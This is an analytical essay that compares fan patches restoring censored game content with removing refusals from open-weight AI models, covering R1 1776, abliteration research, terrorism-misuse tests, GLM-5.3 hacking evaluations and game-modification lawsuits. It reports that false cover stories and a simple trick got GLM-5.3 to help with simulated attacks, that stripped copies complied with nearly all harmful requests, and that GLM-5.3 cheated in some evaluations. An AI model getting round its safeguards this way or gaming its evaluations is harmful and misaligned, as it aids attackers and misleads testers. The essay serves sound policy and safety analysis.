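*Guilty Gear Strive*, a Japanese fighting game from 2021, includes a glossary of its fictional world. Soon after the game's release, an update removed the glossary's references to Taiwan, Tibet and the Uyghurs. According to PC Gamer's *Guilty Gear Strive mod restores references to Taiwan, Tibet, and Uyghurs*, the change affected two sentences. The update notes did not mention it, and neither the developer, Arc System Works, nor the publisher, Bandai Namco, explained it. Players widely assumed the companies wanted to avoid trouble with Chinese censors. They had some reason to think so, because the horror game *Devotion* had disappeared from Steam in 2019 over an image that seemed to mock Xi Jinping. Fans soon released a patch that restored the glossary entry.

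The closest AI counterpart is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity published in 2025. Perplexity retrained R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese authorities censor. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found that some smaller versions of DeepSeek's models refused politically sensitive requests more often than harmful ones.

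eWeek describes what the retraining changed. When researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, DeepSeek's original repeated China's claim to the island and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis and mentioned that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human markers and other AI models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer, according to Perplexity's *R1 1776*. The company also tested the model's mathematics and reasoning, and concluded that the retraining had not damaged these abilities.

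Counting evasion as well as refusal was sensible. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected political questions, for instance by sending the user to official channels, in 23 per cent of their answers in Chinese but only 2 per cent of those in English. A tester who counted only outright refusals in English would miss much of the censorship.

Microsoft tested R1 1776 in April 2025, when it released its own retrained version of R1. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 1776 responded to 99.1 per cent of them and Microsoft's version to 99.3 per cent. Microsoft reports that its version's rate was 2.2 times that of DeepSeek's original, which implies that the original responded to about 45 per cent.

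The same researchers found R1 1776's answers less satisfactory than their own model's, probably because many of R1 1776's answers followed a template and did not quite fit the question. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the documentation for its model, also reports that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a mathematics test in Chinese, contrary to Perplexity's assurance. Microsoft was promoting a competing model, so its criticisms call for some caution, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often R1 1776 responded.

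Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a more serious fault. They tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, in full and in a compressed form that stores each weight less precisely. The compressed version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the full version refused none of them. For example, the full version could explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the compressed one refused with an apology. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own online service had been running the compressed version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

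*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* offers the guess that the retraining was so delicate that rounding errors undid it. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that the retraining made the model answer by lowering a single weight from 0.50 to 0.46. A compressed copy that keeps one decimal place stores both numbers as 0.5, so the change disappears. Most people who run models at home use compressed copies, so a test of the full version may not show how their copy behaves.

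A decensor patch is much easier to check than Perplexity's work, because anyone can compare the two restored sentences with the original glossary. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model contained detailed information about subjects it refused to discuss, so part of Perplexity's work was to restore access to that information. But Perplexity also had to decide what a good answer about Taiwan looks like. It calls the results "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but someone in Beijing or Taipei might disagree.

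The intermediate view is most convincing when the restriction removed is political censorship. A player who reads about Tibet in a game's glossary, or a student who asks a model about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, puts no one else in danger.

### Taste and sexual content

A company may also cut something simply because it looks bad. The publisher of the Japanese game *Neptunia: Sisters VS Sisters* removed words such as "ass" and renamed a weapon called a "bastard sword", though Niche Gamer points out that the game was already rated for teenagers. Fans put the words back. PC Gamer mentions another fan patch, which restored the "infamous butt shots" that the remastered *Mass Effect* had toned down.

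The equivalent request to an AI model is for a sexual story about fictional adults. Rager and colleagues found that Meta's Llama, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, R1 1776 and DeepSeek's model all refused sexual and adult content. A novelist who removes that refusal and keeps the story private affects nobody else, much like a player who restores a bedroom scene.

The maker does have an interest of its own. PC Gamer reported that the developer of *Code Violet* blamed "vulgar" fan modifications for the lack of a PC version. If that was the real reason, players who did not want such modifications also lost the chance to buy a PC version, but this is a small harm compared with those that follow.

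The *Tokyo Mirage Sessions* patch restored the characters' original ages along with their bikinis. A patch that turns an adult in swimwear back into a seventeen-year-old reverses a change that had a better purpose than protecting Nintendo's image, because sexual content involving minors is not a matter of taste.

People who hold the intermediate view have good reason to keep refusals of sexual content involving children for everyone, even where a country's criminal law does not cover invented characters. The argument that an invented character cannot be hurt is weaker for a model than for a game, because a game's characters are fixed, while a model works from whatever the user describes and has no way to check whether the child in a request exists. Calling a character an adult does not help if the description or picture is plainly of a child. Even the Palo Alto start-up that sells a model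 without most of its safety behaviour bars descriptions of child sexual abuse.

Images of real people raise a similar problem, since the person pictured has not agreed to it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes tools for making sexual images of teenage celebrities, some of them minors. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the tools after Transformer sent it links to them. Adults are also targets, and in June 2026 Transformer reported "nudification" tools on the same site aimed at a former Trump cabinet official.

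Unlike a chatbot that has lost its refusals, these tools were built for this purpose. But they show that a refusal to undress a stranger protects the stranger. Game patches seldom raise this issue, because most game characters are invented. In one exception, a hosting site took down modifications that replaced Captain America with Trump and Biden in *Marvel Rivals*, though these were closer to political satire than to sexual abuse.

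### Protecting users from themselves

German editions with less blood were partly intended to protect young players, and an adult who installs a blood patch gives up a protection he probably never needed. Some refusals are also protections that an adult may choose to give up. Microsoft warns against using its version of R1 for medical or legal advice because the model is not reliable enough. An adult who understands the warning may still prefer an unreliable answer to none, perhaps because the nearest doctor is a day's journey away.

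This reasoning assumes that the user can weigh the risk. Someone who asks a model about suicide may be in no state to do so, and that is when a refusal is most useful to them. Children are another exception. The over-18s patch for *Evenicle 2* is kept apart from the game that Steam sells, so a player has to look for it, but anyone in the household can use a downloaded model. The intermediate view therefore supports letting an adult alter a private copy more strongly than it supports publishing a model that no longer refuses requests about self-harm.

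### Weapons and attacks

No familiar game patch has much in common with removing a model's refusal to help build a weapon. A patch might restore a scene in which a character makes a bomb, but the writers wanted an exciting scene, not working instructions. Cheats for online games affect people who never agreed to them, but those people only lose a match, and the cheats don't restore anything a publisher censored. The Hot Coffee modification cost Rockstar a great deal of money but put nobody in physical danger.

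Game publishers have therefore never had to decide whether to tolerate a patch that could help someone kill a stranger. A person who holds the intermediate view can approve of every patch in the table above and still want AI models to refuse such help.

Developers seem to agree more about these refusals than about political ones. All four models that Rager and colleagues compared refused requests about weapons and explosives, while their behaviour on politics varied greatly. This agreement between American and Chinese companies does not prove that the refusals protect the public and not just one company or government, because three of the four models descend from Meta's Llama and may have inherited some of its refusals. All four also refused sexual content, so the agreement may only show that companies are cautious about the same things.

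### Removing one kind of refusal without the others

The intermediate view requires people to remove some refusals and leave the rest, but the usual methods do not do this. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker in Transformer in November 2026, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Stokel-Walker presents this as typical of wider uncertainty among AI researchers about whether sites should host the resulting models.

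Being torn does not commit Arditi to sorting refusals by purpose, and abliteration makes such a sorting hard to act on.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that models represent them differently inside. Yet when the researchers suppressed the pattern behind safety refusals, those concerning hate speech, crime, inappropriate content and professional advice all collapsed. Models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were too vague to answer or asked for something they could not do. A general removal therefore does not preserve most of the distinctions that matter to the intermediate view, even though they exist inside the model.

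A more selective alteration can also have unintended effects. Hinkley and Najafirad (2026), in *Residual Paving*, tried to remove only chosen refusals from a small Google model, and cut the refusal rate for those requests from 88.6 to 4.0 per cent. But the refusal rate for other harmful requests, which they had wanted to leave unchanged, also fell from 81.6 to 65.3 per cent, or from 80 to 64 of the 98 requests in the test. The sample is small, so the true loss could be noticeably larger or smaller.

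Microsoft had more success with R1. Hassan and colleagues combined training on the blocked political topics with further safety training. In a test with 320 harmful requests, their version produced less than half as much harmful content as either DeepSeek's original or R1 1776. It still responded to nearly all the political prompts. In one published example, about car theft, the original and R1 1776 both described how thieves had worked. Microsoft's version declined to give instructions but then mentioned several of the same weaknesses.

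This is good evidence that political refusals can be removed without removing others, at least when a large company pays for both kinds of training. It is less clear that a volunteer could do the same. R1 was also an unusually favourable starting point, because its safeguards against harmful requests had much room for improvement.

Someone who strips every refusal from a model to discuss Tiananmen Square may publish the same file as someone who does it to write malicious software. The intermediate view would therefore have to judge a published model by what it still refuses, not by its maker's motives. Hugging Face's content rules, by contrast, prohibit models designed for certain harmful purposes.

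### Disputes over whom a refusal protects

Even if a method could remove only the chosen restrictions, people would still disagree about which ones to choose. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as a politically motivated kind of refusal and calls it "inherently challenging" to distinguish from other refusals. Rager and colleagues could list what a model refused but could not determine why. The developer may have intended a refusal, or the model may have generalised too far from its training. Neither company explained the *Guilty Gear* cut, so its purpose is also a guess, though a reasonable one.

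Governments seldom admit that a restriction serves only themselves. They can defend censorship as protecting other people by saying that talk of protest threatens public order. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* compares requests about collective action that differ only in whether they concern China, a foreign country or an invented name. If a model helps with a protest everywhere except China, public safety is a poor explanation for the refusal.

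Other cases are harder to classify with this test. German publishers used to remove Nazi symbols from games. A player might see this as the state sanitising history, while someone whose family the Nazis persecuted might see it as protection against people who still admire the Nazis. Both could accept the classification but put a patch that restores the symbols in different rows of the table.

In cybersecurity, whether a refusal protects people can depend on who is asking. Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it with "tens of thousands of automated actions". Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the guardrails on American models hampered the company's defence, and that it turned to a Chinese open model for help. Refusals about hacking are supposed to protect the victims of attacks, and the same refusal might have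 protected Hugging Face if the attacker had been the one asking. Nobody can tell from the wording of a request alone whether refusing it would protect a victim or hinder one.

The phrase "other people" also causes a problem. Microsoft's version of R1 will not reproduce the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", citing copyright, though DeepSeek's original and R1 1776 both attempted them. That refusal protects a songwriter, who is another person. But if copyright holders count as other people, so do game publishers, and then even a harmless fan translation affects someone who did not agree to it. To avoid treating a lost royalty like a poisoning, people who hold the intermediate view must also consider how serious the harm is and how likely the alteration is to cause it.

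## What the evidence shows about harm

AI models with their safety behaviour removed do what testers ask almost every time, but they hardly appear in the public record of real attacks. Researchers have tested what AI models will tell someone with a violent or criminal purpose, and a few have checked whether the answers go beyond what that person could have found alone. Security agencies and campaigners keep some record of attacks in which people used AI.

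### What models will tell a would-be terrorist

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, drew up a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. In a 2026 pilot, it tested 26 of them on 23 open-weight models and four closed ones, and collected nearly 2,500 responses. The testers sent each request as a single message. Unlike a determined user, they did not ask again after a refusal, try to trick the model or build up to a request over a long conversation.

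Hadley therefore treats the figures as minimums. That is fair with regard to persistence, but the other 126 kinds of misuse could have produced more or fewer refusals. The testers judged that about a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack.

The stated purpose of a request strongly affected whether models complied. The testers wrote requests with the same technical content but with an openly harmful purpose, no particular purpose, or a claim to be doing research. Models complied with 17 per cent of the openly harmful versions and 42 per cent of the research versions. Developers also seem to have trained their models for the questions they expected. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or running operations with AI agents.

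Two of the 27 models were publicly posted copies with their safety behaviour removed. One complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with all of them, compared with an average of 80 per cent for the altered models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Two models are too few to give a general rate, and the requests differed between the two studies.

A user who is prepared to lie clearly gains less from a stripped model than one who isn't. The two stripped models complied at least five times as often as models did on average when the user admitted a harmful purpose, but only a little over twice as often as models did on average when the user claimed to be a researcher. These ratios are rough because the averages include the stripped models, and because each average covers one version of the requests while the stripped models' own rates cover all three.

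Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest models in the pilot, with China's MiniMax close behind. The pilot therefore did not show that closed models are always safer. However, users can still remove Falcon3's refusals.

### The search-engine objection

Sceptics of warnings about AI and terrorism often object that the user could have found the same answer with a search engine. Tech Against Terrorism tried to test this by using software to run web searches equivalent to a request and collect what a competent person might find in a comparable time. Testers then graded how far the model's answer went beyond the search results. They also judged the accuracy of answers on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects.

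Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on these subjects that went beyond the public material. Nine of them gave at least one answer that the testers considered accurate and detailed enough to act on.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the objection, that a model never adds anything. But counting the models that gave at least one such answer measures how widespread the failure is, not how often it happens. A plotter with months to search could also find more than the software did in the time it had. Nobody in the test tried to use the answers, and only an uplift study could show whether the extra detail helps anyone succeed.

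At most two of the fifteen models were safety-stripped, so at least thirteen of the fifteen, and at least seven of the nine, still had their original refusals. The pilot is therefore better evidence that ordinary models sometimes give dangerous help than that such help depends on stripping.

Hadley thinks the objection also wrongly assumes that a person becomes able to build a device by reading a single paragraph. He expects help to build up over a long conversation, but the testers did not measure this because they allowed only one message per request.

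### Software built on stripped models

Another way to look for harm is to see what people build. 10a Labs narrowed 44,705 candidate projects on GitHub down to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a safety-stripped model. It classed 411 of these as malicious, the quarter mentioned earlier.

10a Labs counted an application as malicious if its maker had designed it for hacking, fraud or writing malicious software, or for content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no category for harmless software, so even a program that summarises documents was classed as ambiguous at best.

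A language model did the sorting and nobody checked it, as with the survey's count of models. It could have classed a teaching tool for security students as criminal, or missed a fraud tool with a bland description. The survey includes 257 cybersecurity tools and nine programs dedicated to generating malicious software. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 were something else, such as chatbots. The last part of the definition is broad enough to cover many of them.

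The existence of an application also doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. GitHub users can star a project, which works like a public bookmark, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. One account's two tools, advertised for hacking and for generating malware, had 201 and 25. Stars are a poor guide to criminal use, because criminals have little reason to bookmark anything in public. Still, the low average suggests that most of the projects reached few people.

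The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before a free program automated the removal of refusals. 10a Labs links the increase to easier ways of installing and running models at home. If that is right, the makers of malicious software depended less on a growing supply of models with their refusals removed than on having one or two that were easy to run.

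### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing a model's refusals does not teach it anything new, so the original model's capability limits what a stripped copy can do. In July 2026 AISI estimated this limit for hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for a specialist with ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

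AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack by themselves. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap of 4 to 7 months between open and closed models comes from the two comparisons together. For most of 2025 it had been 6 to 10 months.

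The upper figure is less certain, because AISI had only a few simulated networks to compare. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded in one might fail against a well-guarded company. But the testers did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a similar estimate. It rates the model as equal to a closed model from February 2026 in hacking and to one from December 2025 in general ability. Some press coverage made the gap look smaller. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when working as an agent. But GPT-5.5 was one of two closed models that suddenly improved at hacking in April, and AISI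 did not assume that open models would match that improvement.

A model's price may matter as much to an attacker as its capability. At advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

### GLM-5.3 and the browser tests

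Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, showed how quickly the limit can move. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model, then released them under a permissive licence. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which concluded that the open model's abilities were similarly strong to those of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

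*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises their main test, in which models tried to build exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to break into a program. The models worked on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent, and Mythos Preview in 56. Two equally capable models would often differ by six through chance alone.

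Known flaws are a limited test, since the browser's maker may already have fixed them. Anthropic therefore also had an expert use GLM-5.3 for a day on another target, the code engine of a popular browser. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unreported flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

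In another test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2, which is only about two months older than GLM-5.3, did not succeed in any of its attempts.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming result. But Blanco reports that CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the American frontier. That matches the interval between Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in August. The security testing company Irregular had more mixed results. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in other evaluations. Testers have to check for cheating because it can give a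 model a good score for a skill it lacks.

### Where stripping adds little

A capable model is most dangerous if it will help anyone who asks. Fasano and colleagues tested whether they could get GLM-5.3 to help with simulated attacks. The last column of the table below shows the difference between each success rate and the rate for a copy with its safety behaviour removed.

| How the testers approached GLM-5.3 | Success rate | Most that stripping could add |
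|---|---|---|
| With a false cover story | 64 per cent | 36 percentage points |
| With another simple trick | 92 per cent | 8 percentage points |
| By using a safety-stripped copy | 100 per cent | – |

A criminal who knows the more effective trick gains very little except convenience from a model stripped of its safety behaviour. The tricks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The simulations ran no code, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out, so they measured whether the model would help, not whether an attack would have worked.

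GLM-5.3's refusals still had some effect on people who used no tricks. In standard tests, the model refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. After Anthropic's researchers stripped out most of this behaviour, it refused 2 or 3 per cent in two of the tests and 12 per cent in another, with almost no loss of ability. Their first attempt used about $4,400 of computing. An attacker would not have to pay that, because other developers published stripped copies within days of the model's release.

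Safeguards on other open models were even less effective against hacking requests. AISI found that safeguards barely affected its tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. British and American government testers similarly found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Removing a model's refusals cannot make it much more helpful to an attacker if it already does what the attacker wants.

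The models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot refused about 80 per cent of single requests about explosives, so stripping could raise compliance by as much as 80 percentage points. They already complied with about two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, so compliance there could rise by only about 33 points. On this evidence, the critics' case against stripping is stronger for explosives than for hacking, provided that the model has accurate information to give.

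This comparison can mislead if it makes weak safeguards look harmless. When a developer releases a capable model that hardly refuses anything, most of the added risk comes from that release. Someone who later publishes a copy with the remaining refusals removed adds to the risk, but may account for only a small part of it.

### Whether attacks have followed

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October 2026 that the predicted wave of attacks had not arrived. He thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold of ability that people associated with Mythos, yet he saw little public evidence that anything had changed in the more than a month since its weights became public. Blanco also found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly, the world would probably have been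 more or less fine. He thought existing trends would have sped up, causing more incidents, but with no sudden leap.

He admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years. His argument is still a useful check on the warnings because it concerns what people did with a capable model rather than what they might do. He also noted that, according to public information, most known attacks involving AI used closed models, not open ones.

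Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that attackers had carried out five serious attacks with GLM-5.3, and that investigators had a one-in-five chance of publicly identifying the model in each case. The chance that they would identify it in none of the five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The absence of publicly identified attacks after a month is therefore weak evidence of safety.

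The same difficulty affects the comparison between open and closed models. Developers keep records only of what people do with closed models, so closed models would dominate the known cases even if attackers used both kinds equally often. Nobody knows how large this distortion is, so critics can't assume that there are unrecorded attacks using open models.

By the end of October, Lambert (2026) was reconsidering his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, which described a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". A disclosure announces a flaw, though, and can come from someone who wants to fix it. Lambert also mentioned a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but considered that industry a poor measure of new harm because thieves have robbed it for years. He thought reports of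 strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working.

On 3 November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

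Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used automated hacking software originally meant for security testing. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency mainly blamed the wide availability of this software, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on a company's computers.

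The two statements are compatible. The attackers in the later report were taking minutes instead of years to find familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, rather than using newly discovered flaws. The agency thought the software made a typical attacker faster and more thorough at a lower cost, but gave them no new abilities. It added that such attacks are noisy and so easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

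The November report weakens Lambert's claim that little had changed, but it fits his prediction of more incidents without a sudden leap. It also at least partly supports the critics' concern about cheap open models. The agency did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so the report cannot show how many would have happened without open models. The agency also did not mention safety-stripped models.

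### Which incidents involve stripped models

The deadliest cases come from terrorism. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which people used AI for practical help, involving at least 11 tools. The organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. Hadley considers this an undercount because arrests and trials come months or years after the events, and many cases never lead to a charge.

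The number of deaths is not a measure of uplift. An attacker who used a chatbot to plan a route and then killed ten people would add ten to the total, even if a map would have served just as well. Nor does the total separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots with their refusals in place. The same is true of most of the public evidence:

| Evidence | AI involved | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
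| More than 30 terrorist plots and attacks | At least 11 tools, with no separate figure for stripped models | Real violence |
| Rise in cyberattacks reported in Britain | Open models or resold access | Real attacks |
| Break-in at the European Commission, October 2026 | Automated hacking software | A real attack |
| Attack on Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026 | An autonomous agent | A real attack |
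| 411 malicious applications on GitHub | Safety-stripped models, used or recommended | Software that people could use in attacks |
| NCITE's sessions in Congress | Safety-stripped models | A demonstration |
| Anthropic's simulated attacks | GLM-5.3, both unaltered and stripped | A test |

The real attacks in the table involve AI in general, while the entries that clearly involve stripped models are software, demonstrations or tests. Attackers may still have used stripped models, since such cases could easily go unnoticed. But the evidence doesn't support attributing the 70 deaths or the British attacks to the removal of refusals.

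The tools on Hugging Face for making sexual images of real people come closest to an exception, because the people in the pictures are identifiable victims. But these tools were built for that purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots whose safety behaviour has been removed.

### How the record compares with game patches

Fan patches have done harm too, but nearly all of it to companies. The most expensive case was "Hot Coffee", which led the big American shops to stop selling Rockstar's game. Other patches may have reduced publishers' sales. A bad patch can also crash a player's game and waste their evening. No one in the disputes between fans and publishers claimed that a patch had helped to injure a stranger.

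Investigators have not publicly tied any of the attacks described above to a safety-stripped model, so judged only by confirmed attacks, these models do not look much worse than fan patches. The record for fan patches is more reassuring, however, because fans have been translating games since at least 1993 and a restored scene can do no more to an outsider now than it could then. Models that build browser exploits as well as GLM-5.3 does have been available to download and strip only since August 2026.

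Suppose an activity leads to a serious attack once every two years on average, and the attacks come at random. The chance of seeing none in 33 years is less than one in ten million, so 33 years without an attack would rule out such a rate. Three months without an attack would rule out very little, because even at this rate the chance of that is 88 per cent.

Even a longer record without attacks for one model might not apply to the next. GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program in Anthropic's tests, but GLM-5.3 did about two months later. Years without an attack involving GLM-5.2 would have been poor evidence about what people could do with GLM-5.3.

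## Who has the legal right to forbid a modification

A company can tolerate a modification only if it has the right to forbid it, and game publishers usually do. Judges in the United States, Japan and the European Union have ruled on products that change how a game plays. They disagree about temporary changes, but their reasoning gives publishers a good case against most fan patches. Developers of open-weight models are in a weaker position, because many have given everyone written permission to alter their models and the others may not own anything that would let them object.

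### Changes that disappear when the game ends

The Game Genie, a device sold in the early 1990s, fitted between a cartridge and a Nintendo console. While a game ran, it replaced values on their way to the console's processor, which could give a character extra lives or let it float over obstacles. It could change up to three features of a game and did not alter the cartridge. Nintendo asked the courts to stop Lewis Galoob Toys from selling it, arguing that the altered display was a derivative work, meaning a new work based on a copyrighted one. Under American law, only the copyright holder may make or authorise derivative works.

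Nintendo lost *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1992). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, held that a derivative work must incorporate the original in some "concrete or permanent form". The effects of Galoob's Game Genie were temporary, and it could display nothing without a Nintendo console and cartridge. The judges compared using it to pointing a kaleidoscope at a painting, which does not necessarily create an unlawful copy.

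The judges added that Galoob would have won even if the altered displays had been derivative works, because families playing at home were making fair use of the games. Fair use is an exception that lets people use copyrighted material in reasonable ways without permission. The families had paid for the games, and Nintendo had neither shown any harm to its sales nor planned to sell altered versions itself. The judges wrote that a company that distributes a work "cannot dictate how that work is to be enjoyed", and Hartford says much the same about his computer.

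Sony also lost in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024). Datel, which makes accessories for Sony's consoles, sold software that let players of the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge* use the speed boost without limit and choose drivers they had not yet unlocked. The software ran alongside the game and changed values that the game had stored temporarily in the console's memory. The court held that the EU's directive on computer programs protects a program's code because the program can be reproduced from it. The values in memory did not allow that, so the directive did not protect them.

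The German court that had referred the question to the European judges applied their answer in July 2025 and ruled against Sony. But Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* explains that the victory was narrow. On the same day, the German judges sent a case about advertisement blockers back to a lower court because the blocker might have interfered with code that a website generates, not just with temporary data. The European judges had also declined to consider a second directive, which covers a game's pictures and sound.

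Both rulings protect cheats better than they protect fan patches. A patch normally changes files that stay on the player's disk, so the patched game exists in a permanent form. The decensor patch most like a Game Genie would be a program that switched on a locked scene in memory without changing or copying any file. An American translator could still argue fair use, but would have more trouble than Galoob did on the question of sales, because Nintendo had no plans to sell a version of its games with extra lives, whereas publishers do sell translations, sometimes years after the original.

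In *Case for Recovery of Damages, etc.* (2001), the Supreme Court of Japan took a much stricter view of temporary changes. The case concerned *Tokimeki Memorial*, a game in which the player is a pupil at a fictional high school and hopes that a girl will declare her love on graduation day. Nine visible scores, such as knowledge and appearance, and three hidden ones decide whether she does. The player starts with low scores and spends three school years raising them.

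An importer sold 522 memory cards that held ready-made scores for the hero of a game. Some of the data let him begin school with scores so high that the girl appeared at once instead of much later. Other data took him almost to graduation with her love guaranteed. Although the cards did not rewrite the game's program, the court held that the scores expressed the hero's character and that changing them took the story beyond its planned limits. This infringed the author's right of integrity, which is the right to keep a work as it is. The importer was liable for damages because it had sold the cards for others to use and their only purpose was to alter the game.

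On this reasoning, a publisher in Japan may be able to object to a patch even if it has not reduced sales. The judges did not have to decide whether a publisher could also object to a decensor patch, which can bring a foreign edition closer to the original. The *Tokyo Mirage Sessions* fans could have argued that they were repairing the work. Nintendo could have replied that it had approved both versions and had the right to choose between them.

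### Why leaving out the game is not a complete defence

Fan translators say a patch without the game is harmless because nobody can play it. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar argument in *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc.* (1998). *Duke Nukem 3D*, a shooting game, came with 29 levels and a program for building more. FormGen, one of the companies behind it, encouraged players to share their levels online. Micro Star, a software distributor, downloaded 300 of these levels and sold them on a CD.

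Each level file specified which pictures the game should put where but contained no pictures. The judges compared it to a paint-by-numbers kit without the paint. Micro Star argued that it had therefore copied nothing of FormGen's. The judges disagreed for two reasons. First, an exact description of a display can be a permanent form of it, as sheet music is for a melody. Second, the protected work was Duke Nukem's story, and the new levels were sequels to it. A book about him would also have infringed the copyright, even without illustrations.

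A fan translation is more exposed to a copyright claim than those levels were. American copyright law gives translation as its first example of a derivative work, and a translated script retells the original story line by line. The patch may contain none of the publisher's Japanese text, but the level files contained none of FormGen's pictures, and that did not protect Micro Star. The judges also counted it against Micro Star that its files worked only with *Duke Nukem 3D*, although dependence on the original had helped the defendant in the Game Genie case. They reasoned that files that also worked with an unrelated game might have told a different story.

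Whether a copyright holder can forbid a decensor patch depends largely on where the restored material comes from. A patch that unlocks a scene already on the player's disc copies very little. The *Tokyo Mirage Sessions* patch used files from the Japanese edition, which gave Nintendo a simpler complaint than FormGen's. Distributing only a small part of the game limits the harm to sales but does not make copying that part lawful.

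Micro Star's fair use defence failed largely because the company was selling the levels. Fans who give patches away are in a better position, though the decision does not establish how much better. FormGen's terms had required players to share levels "solely for free", and the judges accepted that FormGen might have given up its right to stop free sharing. But they held that a company abandons a right only through an overt act that shows it intends to. Nintendo's silence about *Mother 3* is hardly such an act, so on this test it could still object to the patch today.

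The decision was also preliminary. The judges found that FormGen was likely to win at trial and ordered a ban on sales in the meantime.

### Tecmo's lawsuit

In January 2005 the Japanese publisher Tecmo sued two men in Chicago over a fan website, NinjaHacker.net. One ran the site and the other hosted it. Its members had worked out how to change the appearance of characters in *Dead or Alive Xtreme Beach Volleyball* and other Xbox games, and some of their designs made the characters naked. In GameSpot's *Tecmo lawsuit tackles volleyball voyeurs*, Tecmo's general manager said that nudity was not the issue and that the company was defending its intellectual property.

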